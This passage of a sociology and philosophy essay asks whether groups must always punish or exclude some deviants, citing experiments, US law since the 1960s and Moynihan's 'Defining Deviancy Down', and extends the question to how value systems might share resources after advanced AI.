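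Researchers disagree about whether groups are generally harder on their own deviants or on outsiders. *Norm violators as threats and opportunities* (Levine and Marques, 2016) reviews research on the "black sheep effect", in which people judge a deviant member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing. In *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants* (2015), however, participants thought worse of their own group's deviant but did not act more aggressively towards him. In the first experiment of *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* (2024), participants punished outsiders more harshly than members of their own group, though they were no more likely to reject outsiders as partners.

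Groups also tolerate some deviants. According to Levine and Marques, members may put up with a person who breaks a norm if he helps the group perform well or if they value tolerance. They may also welcome someone who takes the group's position to an extreme, because he makes the group more distinct from its rivals. The same review describes experiments in which a threat increased dissent. Members who cared strongly about their group were most likely to speak against its position when they believed it endangered the group. So a threat may produce more critics as well as more hostility towards them.

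Threats to a group may also produce more wrongdoing. *Threats to Social Identity Can Trigger Social Deviance* reports a correlational study and five experiments in which people who felt that others looked down on their group became more willing to lie, cheat and steal, or to approve of such behavior. Convictions may therefore rise in a threatened community even if its courts have not become stricter. The design of Lauderdale's experiment rules out this explanation, but the historical evidence can't.

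An angry response also doesn't reliably bring a deviant back into line. *Emotional reactions to deviance in groups* (Heerdink, van Kleef and colleagues, 2015) found that each additional angry member made a deviant feel more rejected. This pushed him further from the group's position unless he wanted to be accepted again and the others could see him conform. Benedict's monks and many disowned Quakers met both conditions, but the Quaker missionaries in Boston did not, which may be one reason whipping them failed.

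A finding of this kind should count for little until someone has repeated it. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels* lists two attempts to replicate an often-cited study, and both failed. The study had reported that people resent "moral rebels", who refuse on principle to do what everyone else has done, a result that would have supported Durkheim's account of Socrates.

### Threat, power and the secure group

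It seems that a threat can make a group punish more, but fear alone is probably not enough. Stalin's tribunals could condemn people without hearing a defence. In Louisiana the authorities usually left lynch mobs alone, and most of the victims had little protection from the law. But between 1880 and 1930, law officers and sometimes private citizens stopped about one in three attempted lynchings in the South. A frightened community with independent courts and determined sheriffs might therefore punish no more people than a calm one.

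The finding also gives no reason to think that a secure group must punish. If anything, it suggests that groups punish less as they become safer, though not how much less. Suppose that threatened clubs expel a dissenter in six cases out of ten and safe clubs in two, so that threat triples the rate. Threat would still have a large effect if safe clubs expelled nobody, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show whether a safe club always finds someone to expel.

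A supporter of the inevitability claim could answer that no group is ever entirely secure. That may be true, but a constant threat can't explain why the Soviet state passed 353,000 political death sentences in 1937 and 2,600 in 1939. The degree of threat is what matters, and a group that faces very little may have very little reason to punish.

Schachter's clubs rejected the dissenter when nothing threatened them, which seems to make them better evidence for the claim than groups under threat. But Schachter had planted the dissenter, and he asked the members to rank one another, so someone had to come last. The experiment can't show whether they would have excluded anyone if he had simply asked whether everybody could stay.

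## American standards of deviance since the 1960s

A laboratory group meets for an hour or so, which is too short to show whether a community's list of offences grows or shrinks, but changes in American law cover sixty years. In 1966, when nearly every state treated prostitution, marijuana smoking and homosexuality as crimes, Erikson asked why people thought they endangered the social order. He allowed that they might, but he wanted a thoughtful review before anyone concluded that they did.

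### What became of Erikson's three examples

The law on homosexuality has changed most. In 1966 Illinois was the only state without a law against sodomy, the federal civil service refused to employ gay people, and psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. The American Psychiatric Association dropped the diagnosis in 1973 and the civil service lifted its ban in 1975. State legislatures repealed many of the sodomy laws, and in 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the 13 that remained. Since 2015 every state has had to let same-sex couples marry. Some families and churches still penalise homosexuality, so it remains deviant there.

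American police made about 19,000 marijuana arrests in 1965, more than 400,000 in 1973 and about 870,000 in 2007. By 2023 the number had fallen to about 217,000. Some states had already become more lenient by 2007. Oregon replaced jail with a fine for small amounts in 1973, and California allowed medical use in 1996. Voters in Colorado and Washington legalised recreational use in 2012, and 24 states had legalised it by the end of 2023.

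Federal law has moved more slowly. In 1970 it put marijuana, along with heroin, in Schedule I, the strictest class of controlled drugs. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved only products with federal drug approval or a state medical licence to the less restrictive Schedule III. By the end of October the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had begun to approve more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). A wider proposal was still undecided in November. *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (DEA, 2026) has transcripts of eleven days of hearings on it, and the agency filed its final brief early that month (Angell, 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*). A Denver shop that sells recreational marijuana therefore still breaks federal law.

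Prostitution remains a crime almost everywhere in the United States. Some rural counties in Nevada have licensed brothels since 1971. Rhode Island had no law against indoor prostitution from 1980 until 2009, when it banned the practice again. Elsewhere, blame has shifted from people who sell sex to people who buy it. Texas made buying sex a felony in 2021, and Maine decriminalized selling it in 2023 but kept its penalties for buyers.

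A category of deviance can therefore shrink a great deal, and one of the three has almost disappeared from criminal law. Erikson named all three before anyone knew what would happen to them, so they are better evidence than examples chosen afterwards. But he named them because he doubted they were dangerous, and legislators were always more likely to drop such offences than robbery or arson.

Homosexuality did not become rarer before the law changed, but more Americans came to accept it. The share who told Gallup that same-sex marriages should be legally valid rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to about 70 per cent in the early 2020s. Durkheim's replacement step therefore doesn't apply here, but Erikson's argument about capacity still gives a reason to expect new offenders.

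### Whether new offences took their place

American states have created many new offences since the 1960s. In 1966 no state counted a husband forcing his wife to have sex as rape, but by 1993 every state did, at least in some circumstances. States toughened their drunk driving laws in the 1980s. California made stalking a crime in 1990, and the other states followed within a few years. Sex offender registers also spread across the country in the 1990s.

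The timing doesn't fit the idea that new offences replaced old ones. Most of these laws passed when violent crime was close to its highest recorded level, so legislators still had plenty of serious offences to deal with. Marijuana arrests peaked in 2007, after all of these changes, so the new offences can't have filled a gap left by legalisation. Like the Quakers who turned against slavery, the legislators who finally punished marital rape were responding to a harm that had always been grave, not to a small fault.

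Legislatures also create new offences nearly every year. If a state adds five a year for reasons unrelated to its repeals, someone looking for replacements will soon be able to pair every repeal with a new crime.

States legalised marijuana at different times, which would allow a better test. A researcher could choose a list of minor offences in advance, such as trespass and disorderly conduct, and follow arrests for them in states that legalised early and in similar states that did not. Suppose a state used to make 10,000 marijuana arrests a year. If arrests for the listed offences rise by 9,000 after legalisation but stay flat in the comparison state, replacement is a good explanation. If they rise by 9,000 in both states, something else caused the increase. Police rosters would also help, by showing whether the officers who used to make marijuana arrests were now making the others.

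Prostitution is the closest case to a real substitution of one deviant for another, since legislators have become harsher towards buyers and more lenient towards sellers. But this happened because many people came to see the seller as a victim, and nothing suggests that the courts needed somebody to convict.

### Moynihan's "Defining Deviancy Down"

In *Defining Deviancy Down*, Daniel Patrick Moynihan (1993), a Democratic senator for New York, took from Durkheim the idea that people learn their shared standards by defining what is deviant, and from Erikson the idea that a community can "afford to recognize" only a stable number of offenders. He argued that deviant behaviour in America had grown beyond that limit since the mid-1960s, and that Americans had responded by ceasing to stigmatise some of it and quietly accepting a higher level of the rest as normal.

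Moynihan read Durkheim and Erikson loosely. He called the stable level of deviance "the Durkheim constant", though the idea was Erikson's, and he wrongly thought Durkheim had never considered that a society might have too much crime. He also wrote that Erikson's idea "proved out very well indeed", though Erikson claimed far less for it.

Moynihan sorted the redefinitions into three kinds. He called the emptying of the mental hospitals *altruistic*, because the people behind it meant well. He was present in 1955 when New York's commissioner of mental hygiene told the governor about a new tranquilliser. The number of adults living in the state's mental hospitals fell from 93,314 that year to 11,363 in August 1992. Moynihan helped to draft the national plan for 2,000 community centres to look after such patients, but only about 482 received federal construction money. Many former patients ended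 up sleeping in doorways, and he complained that people now described them as lacking "affordable housing".

This example does not fit Moynihan's thesis well. He saw no reason to believe that mental illness had increased when the hospitals began to empty. The hospitals were overcrowded, but he himself attributed the change to a new drug, a hopeful theory and a failure to build the centres.

The *opportunistic* kind benefits people who make a living from a problem. Moynihan's example was the family. Over thirty years, the share of white children born to unmarried mothers had risen from 1 in 40 to 1 in 5, and the share of black children from 1 in 5 to 2 in 3. He argued that agencies and interest groups gained money and prestige from the resulting troubles, and would lose both if the number of such families fell substantially. In his account, they therefore called these families an alternative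 and asked for larger budgets. He cited a congressional fact sheet that claimed more children had lived with one parent in colonial America, then turned immediately to the programmes that had lost funds.

An agency that wants money has at least as much reason to exaggerate a problem as to call it normal. Erikson's half-empty hospital, for example, asked doctors for more patients. Moynihan had better evidence that relabeling a harm does not remove it. If children of single parents suffered mainly from the shame of being different, they should have suffered less in the 1980s, when such families had become common. A researcher at the National Institutes of Health looked for this improvement and did not find it.

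The *normalizing* kind concerns violent crime, and Moynihan thought it most directly matched Erikson's claim. On St Valentine's Day 1929, four gangsters in Chicago killed seven others. The murders shocked the country and led to two entries in the *World Book Encyclopedia*. In July 1992 someone shot a man, a woman and a teenager in the head in a Bronx apartment, where the police later found a baby alive under a bed. The *New York Times* put the story at the bottom of a page in its second section. Moynihan quoted the political scientist James Q. Wilson's remark that Los Angeles had the equivalent of a St Valentine's Day massacre every weekend.

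These comparisons show that newspapers gave each murder less attention when there were more of them, not that anybody had stopped treating murder as a crime. Moynihan also pointed out that victims reported only 38 per cent of crimes in 1990, but a figure for one year can't show whether victims had become more tolerant.

Near the end of "Defining Deviancy Down", Moynihan himself acknowledged the largest difficulty with his argument. He conceded that the pattern was not rigid, since the country was building prisons "at a prodigious rate" and members of Congress were competing to think up new capital offences. The imprisonment rate had more than tripled since 1970, so Americans had evidently not reached whatever limit there was on the number of offenders they could recognise.

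### Krauthammer's reply and the fall in crime

The columnist Charles Krauthammer answered that November in "Defining Deviancy Up", an essay in *The New Republic*. He accepted Moynihan's main point. SABDA's *Defining Deviancy Down*, an extract on a Bible-study site, quotes him as agreeing that there had been "an explosion of deviancy in family life, criminal behavior and public displays of psychosis". But he argued that Americans were also defining ordinary conduct as deviant. In his view, activists and experts now found child abuse in normal middle-class families, counted clumsy or regretted sex as date rape, and treated insensitive remarks as offences.

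Together, the two essays could describe either the pattern in the constancy claim, with some people leaving the list of deviants as others join it, or two unrelated changes. Neither man counted anything that would show which. Krauthammer's examples also depend on the disputed premise that the newly condemned conduct was ordinary. A woman whose date forced her to have sex would not agree. He also thought the new offences appeared during an explosion of crime, so they can't be an example of Durkheim's society of saints, which condemns minor faults because it has no serious crimes.

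Crime then fell, which neither essay had predicted. The national murder rate dropped from 9.5 per 100,000 people in 1993 to 4.4 in 2014. It jumped in 2020 and had fallen most of the way back by 2024.

Moynihan held that a society adjusts its standards of deviance in both directions, so less crime should have made Americans stricter about what remained. New York City's police did become stricter as crime fell, but they were trying to reduce crime rather than responding to its decline. They started to pursue minor offences in the mid-1990s, when crime was still high, because they believed that tolerating disorder encouraged worse crimes. Arrests for low-level marijuana possession rose from fewer than 1,000 in 1991 to about 50,000 in 2011, while murders fell from more than 2,100 to about 500. Marijuana arrests later fell sharply while crime was still low, and the state legalised the drug in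 2021.

The timing of national changes is worse for Moynihan's argument. If a community stops treating some acts as offences because it has too many to handle, it should do so when crime is high. A few states did reduce marijuana penalties in the 1970s, when crime was high, but full legalisation and same-sex marriage both came after crime had fallen by about half. The prison figures also count against his argument, because officials did not fill the cells with lesser offenders as the number of robbers and burglars fell.

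The evidence from Krauthammer's examples is more mixed. Confirmed cases of child sexual abuse fell by more than half between the early 1990s and 2010, when they should have multiplied if officials had kept widening the definition of child abuse to include ordinary families. On the other hand, employers became much more willing to dismiss men for sexual harassment after the publicity of 2017, when violent crime was low. This sequence fits the replacement claim, but it would also be expected if women who had long objected to harassment were finally heard.

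### How a category can widen when its instances become rare

In most of Gallup's surveys since the early 1990s, a majority of Americans have said there was more crime than a year earlier, even though crime was usually falling. News coverage may be enough to explain this. Another possibility is that people count more things as serious problems as the worst cases disappear.

In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists had extended concepts such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice to new kinds of conduct and to milder cases. He called this "concept creep." His evidence came mainly from how psychologists use these words, so it does not show by itself that anyone was punished more.

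Levari, Gilbert and colleagues looked for a cause in seven experiments, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). In the one closest to Durkheim's society of saints, 84 Harvard students acted as an ethics board. The researchers wrote several hundred short proposals for experiments on people and had 361 other Americans rate them. Some proposals were harmless, such as asking people to list cities they would like to visit, and some were repellent. Others were ambiguous, such as telling people that a plant relieves itching and giving it to them when it would make them itch.

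Each student approved or rejected 240 proposals. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the share fell in steps after the first 96 proposals, from a third to about 4 per cent. This second group became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the first group's standards hardly changed. The statistical term for this difference was 5.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.09 to 7.10), where zero would mean no difference.

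In simpler versions, students judged whether dots were blue or purple, and whether faces were threatening. The effect on the dots persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent people. When the researchers made blue dots more common, students counted fewer shades as blue. This narrowing is roughly the process Moynihan described, though the researchers showed it only for dots, with 22 students.

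A category can widen without keeping the number of rejections constant. Suppose a student starts with equal numbers of ethical, ambiguous and unethical proposals, and rejects all the unethical ones and half the ambiguous ones, or 50 per cent in total. Unethical proposals then fall to 4 per cent, with the rest evenly divided between ethical and ambiguous. Even if she becomes much stricter and rejects three-quarters of the ambiguous proposals, her total falls to 40 per cent. To get back to 50 per cent, she would have to reject nearly all the ambiguous ones. The experiment therefore supports the direction of Durkheim's replacement step, but not Erikson's claim of a constant number.

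### From the laboratory to a community's penalties

Other researchers have replicated the colour result, including in two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. FORRT still nominates the original paper, among others, for replication in *Prevalence-induced concept change* and calls for collaborators.

The opposite effect is also well established. People who search for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage, usually become less willing to say they have found it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects and found that which one appears depends largely on feedback. People who learn after each answer whether they were right tend to miss rare targets, while people who get no feedback tend to widen the category. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 experimental outcomes, also found that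 feedback strengthens the tendency to miss rare targets. *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals also failed to notice fake identity cards when fakes were rare, so experience does not prevent the effect.

A community judging small faults is more like the people who got no feedback. A guard can in principle find out that a card was forged, but a monk has no objective way to check whether gossip was a grave offence. The widening effect is therefore more plausible for moral standards than for airport security.

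*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, reviews a later study by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. If that holds outside the laboratory, people in a quiet town who watch murder trials on television may keep their sense of proportion better than monks in a closed monastery. The review also describes experiments in which people widened the category for women's body size but not for men's, which is hard to explain if the effect is a general feature of human judgment. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a changing mix of examples. It did the opposite of Levari's students, recognising every member of the common category but only 61 per cent of the rare one. However, the network learned from correct answers, so it was closer to the people who got feedback.

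The students in these experiments only pressed a key, and when they rejected a proposal, no researcher lost a job and nobody argued with them. A community that wants to penalise a new fault has to agree on it, find the offenders and put up with their resentment. A court has to apply the same statutory wording even as the judge's impressions change. The experiments also measure a change within one person in one sitting, whereas many of the people who set standards in a safer age are too young to remember the more dangerous one before it.

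In a closer test, groups would make their own rules and fine their own members. The researchers could make serious breaches rare in some groups and common in others, then see whether the groups with few serious breaches began to fine people for things that the other groups ignored. They would also need to charge members for imposing fines, because people may call a small fault wrong but not think it worth punishing.

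## Whether a post-AI order would always exclude some value system

Fines in a laboratory would fall on acts, whereas the people who design a post-AI order would decide which ultimate aims get resources. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines how that decision might go. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They don't mention Durkheim or Erikson, and nobody else appears to have applied the society of saints to such an order, so the claim that the argument applies to one is an inference.

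### How people with different values might share the future

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligent advisers would lead everyone to the same values. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim. They may agree much less once technology lets each group pursue exactly what it wants, just as two people walking from the same spot can end up much farther apart after 100 miles than after ten metres. Even two people who want as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of brain or computer should have them.

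The essay presents moral trade as more promising. In moral trade, people with different moral views make an exchange that gives each of them more of what they think matters. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering. Similarly, people with ordinary values could keep the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, take the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also trade if one is more patient than the other. Or they can share a society. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create beings who have plenty of both.

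Other writers have proposed dividing the cosmos by distance. *Stratified Utopia* describes shells around the Earth, with ordinary values satisfied nearby and stranger ones further out. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) would preserve the Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and devote the rest of the cosmos to producing as much moral value as possible.

Neither plan suits everyone. A person who wants the whole cosmos left as it is would lose nearly all of it under Baum and Owe's plan, and a distant galaxy would not satisfy someone whose only aim is to end suffering on Earth. In a discussion of *Stratified Utopia*, its author had no good answer for people with aims like the latter but thought they were rare. A commenter replied that "somebody is definitely getting shafted in any given future".

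A post-AI order would always exclude some value system if exclusion means that somebody will be disappointed. When one group wants everyone to worship its god and another wants nobody to, they can't both succeed. But a value system is excluded only if its holders get no resources to use for it. A believer who wanted every galaxy and received one has a share, even if he considers the result a disaster.

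### Who gets to bargain

Some value systems might get nothing because nobody powerful holds them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Moorhouse, considers a deal between the United States and China before either knows which of them will dominate. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) Suppose the winner of a race would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each side has an even chance of winning. If each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is 100 times 1 and 10,000 is 100 times 100. A deal that gives each side 5,000 units guarantees it fifty times that amount.

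Both countries gain because each might have lost. A small country with no chance of winning has nothing comparable to offer, so by the same reasoning neither power has a motive to include it. *Carving up the future* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a precedent. Columbus came home in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. The people who already lived there took no part in the negotiations.

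Bargaining power could also get unexpected parties included. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview from 2026, covers proposals for deals with AIs that may not share human aims. A dangerous AI might therefore get a share because people had reason to fear it, even if a harmless philosophy with a few hundred poor adherents got none.

Neither Durkheim nor Erikson explains much about exclusion of this kind, because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the excluded view offensive. There would also be no reason to expect a new exclusion each time an old one ended. If the great powers decided to invite the small countries, they would not need to exclude anyone else.

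### The four claims applied to value systems

Applied to value systems, the inevitability claim is that every settlement will deny at least one of them a share. The replacement claim is that a settlement that has got rid of the most objectionable views will start to exclude milder ones. The constancy claim is that the proportion excluded will stay about the same, and the usefulness claim is that excluding some view helps the others hold together.

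The constancy claim is the hardest to apply to a post-AI order, because there is no agreed way to count value systems. There may be billions if two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of happiness count as having different value systems, or a few dozen if they count as sharing one. Researchers would do better to count the people whose values get nothing, or to measure the resources those people would otherwise have had.

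The other three claims can at least be stated clearly, but the historical evidence for them is mostly about conduct. A settlement could have all the scandals of Durkheim's monastery and still let every group keep its galaxy. An argument that penalties lead to exclusion must also explain why people would want to take a rival group's share or forbid the group to use it.

### Why exclusion might continue

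One possible reason is that people who agree on most things mind their remaining differences more. Durkheim expected this of the saints, and the experiments on widening judgments give it some support. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an economic version, borrowing Freud's phrase "narcissism of small differences". If two people care about worship but worship different gods, and a third cares mostly about the environment, either believer can probably strike a better bargain with the environmentalist than with the other believer, because no single act of worship will satisfy both believers.

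This shows only that similar groups may have little to trade. They could still leave each other alone. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that many very rich people will have met their easily satisfied wants and be left with aims for which twice the resources are twice as good. Groups with such aims would compete for every galaxy.

Suppose ten of these groups hold a tenth of the cosmos each. If nine of them exclude the tenth and divide its portion, each goes from 10 per cent to 11.1 per cent, and by its own standards the future becomes 11 per cent better. A bare majority of six could exclude the other four and take 16.7 per cent each. In either case, the remaining groups have the same incentive to exclude again, and the fewer they are, the more each gains from the next exclusion. Groups could do this without being scandalised by those they exclude, although they could use a scandal as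 a pretext.

Erikson's theory suggests a different motive for exclusion. If a group learns what it stands for by confronting people who cross its limits, a settlement that covers everyone would have to find such people among its own members, since it has no foreign enemy or disreputable neighbour to compare itself with. In a discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of Moorhouse's paper, one commenter proposed that the United States and China build a single superintelligence and divide the influence over it. Another added that this would also help them present a united front to any alien civilisation. This is only one remark on a forum, but it suggests how readily people look for a new outsider when old rivals join forces.

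AI could also make exclusion much cheaper to enforce. Colonial magistrates depended on constables and informers, and Blumstein and Cohen thought the cost of courts and prisons would stop punishment from rising too far. Moorhouse describes AI systems that could monitor a treaty and retaliate against a breach, even when retaliation no longer helped the side that had installed them. Such systems would not tire or become expensive, and they would not rely on a sheriff who might sympathize with the offender and choose not to enforce the rules. But cheap enforcement does not give a community a motive to exclude people. When the Dutch government had spare prison cells, it rented them out instead of finding more people to imprison.

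Threats are a more serious reason to exclude someone. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat many animals. If she carries out the threat, the damage may be enormous. Suppose carrying out threats uses 1 per cent of all resources, and a unit of the worst outcomes is 100 times as bad as a unit of the best is good. The future as a whole is then worse than nothing. People who believe this will want to keep anyone who might make such threats away from power, even if the risk is small.

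Those people would be hard to identify. Laws forbid blackmail and extortion, but it is legal to ask a friend for money and say that you will be sad if he refuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the line may be very difficult to draw objectively. A settlement that began by excluding extortionists might go on to exclude groups that bargain hard, and later groups whose beliefs merely make extortion seem likely. This is the most plausible way for Durkheim's replacement step to affect value systems, because fear would also encourage people to widen the category, and groups do seem to punish more when they are threatened.

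Finally, a majority can exclude a value system without intending to, if it bans a broad enough range of acts. Most rich countries make it a crime to supply MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't value but a minority values highly. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill suggests that to a hedonist this is arguably a ban on the best goods anyone can buy. A future majority might similarly ban the experiences hedonists wanted to fill their galaxies with. The hedonists would keep the galaxies but could not use them for what they cared about most.

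### Why it might stop

Durkheim's argument does not account for offences that end because people lose the opportunity to commit them, and this gap matters more here than in any of the historical cases. Abundance might end most conflicts between value systems because nobody needs the same land any more. The sect that wanted all fishing to end, for example, could have an ocean of its own. In that case nobody's feelings would have to grow stronger, and there would be no reason to expect people to turn on milder views.

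Including such groups could require almost no resources. If a settlement has a billion galaxies to distribute and a thousand groups would each be content with one, satisfying them all takes a millionth of the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend setting aside a small share for views that are easy to satisfy.

Distance won't satisfy everyone, though. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong wherever it happens will object to it in another galaxy too, and people with this concern are the most likely to care how the whole cosmos is used. Abundance should therefore end disputes over territory more reliably than disputes over suffering.

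Excluding people can also leave the rest worse off. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In its main example, a million people own a galaxy each. Each person would most like to fill their galaxy with copies of themselves, and values a galaxy devoted to a shared good, perhaps flourishing civilisations, a thousandth as much. If they all agree to produce the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of it, which is worth a thousand times as much to them as one galaxy of copies.

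If the group refuses to deal with 50,000 people whose private aims it dislikes, the others are only 950 times better off, so they have some reason to tolerate the 50,000. But they would lose nothing by excluding them if they could also seize their 50,000 galaxies. The incentive to include people therefore depends on secure property, which a hostile majority might abolish.

In the same example, an aim can end up with nothing although nobody has excluded it. After the bargain, no galaxy contains copies of its owner, because every owner preferred the exchange. This is not exclusion in any sense that should worry people. It would be different if a government taxed everyone to fund the shared good, because some people would then pay for something they didn't value. Forethought also warns that the shared aim might be a bad one, such as sadism.

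The ten rival groups also have a reason for restraint. Each can see that it might be excluded next, so they may all prefer a rule, made at the start, that no majority can take away a group's share. Whether the rule lasts depends on who enforces it, and easy, reliable enforcement would help the minority. Rituals can also meet the need for contrast by marking a group's limits without a victim. For example, a settlement could hold an annual performance of everything it rejects.

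### Removing the worst five per cent

Whether some value system would always be excluded depends largely on how the rule for exclusion is worded. Suppose a settlement starts with 1,000 value systems, counted in some agreed way, and reviews them every 25 years, each time removing the 5 per cent of those remaining that the others find least acceptable. After *n* reviews, the share still included is 0.95 to the power *n*.

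| Reviews | Years | Value systems left under the 5 per cent rule | Value systems left under a fixed ban that 30 of them break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 25 | 950 | 970 |
| 13 | 325 | 513 | 970 |
| 14 | 350 | 488 | 970 |
| 45 | 1,125 | 99 | 970 |

If each review removes 5 per cent of the remaining value systems, fewer than half are left after 14 reviews. The first review may well remove the sadists, but the fourteenth removes views that nobody complained about in the first century. Only rounding determines where the removals end. If officials round down, they stop at 19 systems, because 5 per cent of 19 is less than one, but if they round up, they continue until none are left.

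The last column shows an absolute rule that excludes any value system whose holders would use their share for torture. If 30 would do so at the start, the first review removes them, and later reviews remove nobody unless a new system of this kind appears. The other 970 may still dislike one another, but they cannot use the rule to exclude each other for that.

A defender of Durkheim would answer that once nobody tortured, people would read the ban on torture more broadly, perhaps applying it to painful punishments and then to indifference to pain. This could happen, but it wouldn't necessarily exclude most value systems. Suppose each new reading excludes only two-thirds as many as the one before, so 30, then 20, then about 13. The total would never exceed 90. If each new reading excluded 30 more, all 1,000 would be gone at the thirty-fourth review. Both are cases of replacement, but a settlement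 could easily accommodate the first.

It also matters whether excluded value systems can return. Suppose the 5 per cent rule stays in force, but each review also readmits a tenth of the excluded systems. The number included then settles at about two-thirds of the total, where as many systems return as leave. The excluded share would stay constant, as Erikson expected of offenders, but only because the rules fix both percentages.

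### Many communities and a right to leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed an arrangement in which every community may exclude people while the society as a whole excludes almost nobody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick 1974), he listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, and found it incredible that one kind of society could be best for them all. He wanted a framework in which people could found any sort of community, persuade others to join and leave when they liked, but could not impose their own vision on anyone else. If a monastery expelled a monk for complaining, or a commune refused to admit a banker, that person would have somewhere else to go.

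The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes an example from Nozick's later writing. In the 1970s about 6 per cent of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a collective community. They could do so even though they would have lost a vote on how everyone should live.

Nozick thought of the framework as a filter. People try out communities and leave those they don't like, and as communities improve, people reject arrangements they once considered the best available. The filter resembles the 5 per cent rule in that the standard rises with the quality of what is left. But nobody bans anything, so a community with forty contented members can last as long as they do, even if outsiders think poorly of it, and people can revive a form of life that others gave up long ago.

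The framework does exclude the aim of forcing everyone into a single kind of community. Nozick called people with this aim *imperialistic* utopians. His only answer to them was that "you can't satisfy everyone", least of all people who are dissatisfied unless others are too. They still get a share of the world, where they can live as they wish with anyone who agrees to join them, but they can't conquer anyone else. This standard is absolute, so it would exclude nobody if nobody wanted to conquer others.

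Nozick hoped to defend the framework without relying on his moral arguments for liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he could appeal to ignorance. Since nobody knows which communities are best, everyone has reason to favour experiments, which imperialists would end. But the encyclopedia also raises the objection that a contest without rules would be informative too, because it would show which communities can defend themselves. The objection seems right, so the ban on conquest probably needs a moral defence. Imperialists will not accept that defence, so from their point of view the framework imposes other people's values on them.

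Someone also has to guard the framework. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a post on a libertarian blog, reports objections by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas. A state that protects the communities has to collect taxes, which might ruin communities that produce little surplus, such as a group of hermits. The state also has to settle disputes about the right to leave, and its rulings will favour some ways of life over others. A religious community that holds all property in common will find it much harder to survive if every departing member can take a share.

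The right to leave is a weak protection for some beings. Children and animals can't use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people may be able to design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. Such minds could be free to leave and never want to. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to treat them this way will want the framework to forbid it, which would then need a list of forbidden treatment as well as a ban on conquest. People could lengthen that list as their standards rose, so the framework doesn't entirely escape the problem of the saints.

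A right to leave one community also does not include a right to enter another. If every community turns away the same man, he is shut out of all of them, even though no general rule excludes him. In Philadelphia a disowned Quaker could join another church, but a person with repellent views may find that no church accepts him. Abundance would help, because he could start a community of one, but without resources of his own he would depend on the charity of people who had refused to live with him.

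### Whether anyone could undo an exclusion

The limits that Massachusetts enforced did not last, partly because the king in England could stop the hangings. Quakers had also survived elsewhere and could keep coming back, and the magistrates who hated them grew old and died.

A worldwide settlement might have no such escape, because no king would stand above it and nobody could wait outside it for better times. In the next essay of Forethought's series, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions and the first immortal beings among developments that could fix the course of the future. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. That number is a personal judgement, but the mechanisms are plausible. If the magistrates never died and their constables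 never disobeyed, a later change of opinion among everybody else might have no effect.

An excluded view may also lose all its adherents. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a defining religious practice until the federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many people will think this change was for the better, but the same process could eliminate a view that deserved consideration, and the lack of complaints afterwards would look like agreement.

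For this reason, even an absolute rule is risky if nobody can change it. *Carving up the future* proposes a moral floor, a short list of futures that almost everyone can already agree to prevent, such as rule by immortal sadistic dictators or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. These prohibitions seem safe, but the General Court of Massachusetts might well have put religious toleration on its own list in the 1650s. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues that any utopia people designed today would look abhorrent to wiser descendants, and recommends keeping many futures possible. A list of prohibitions is less dangerous than a complete design because it leaves everything else open, but the people who write it could make the same kind of mistake.

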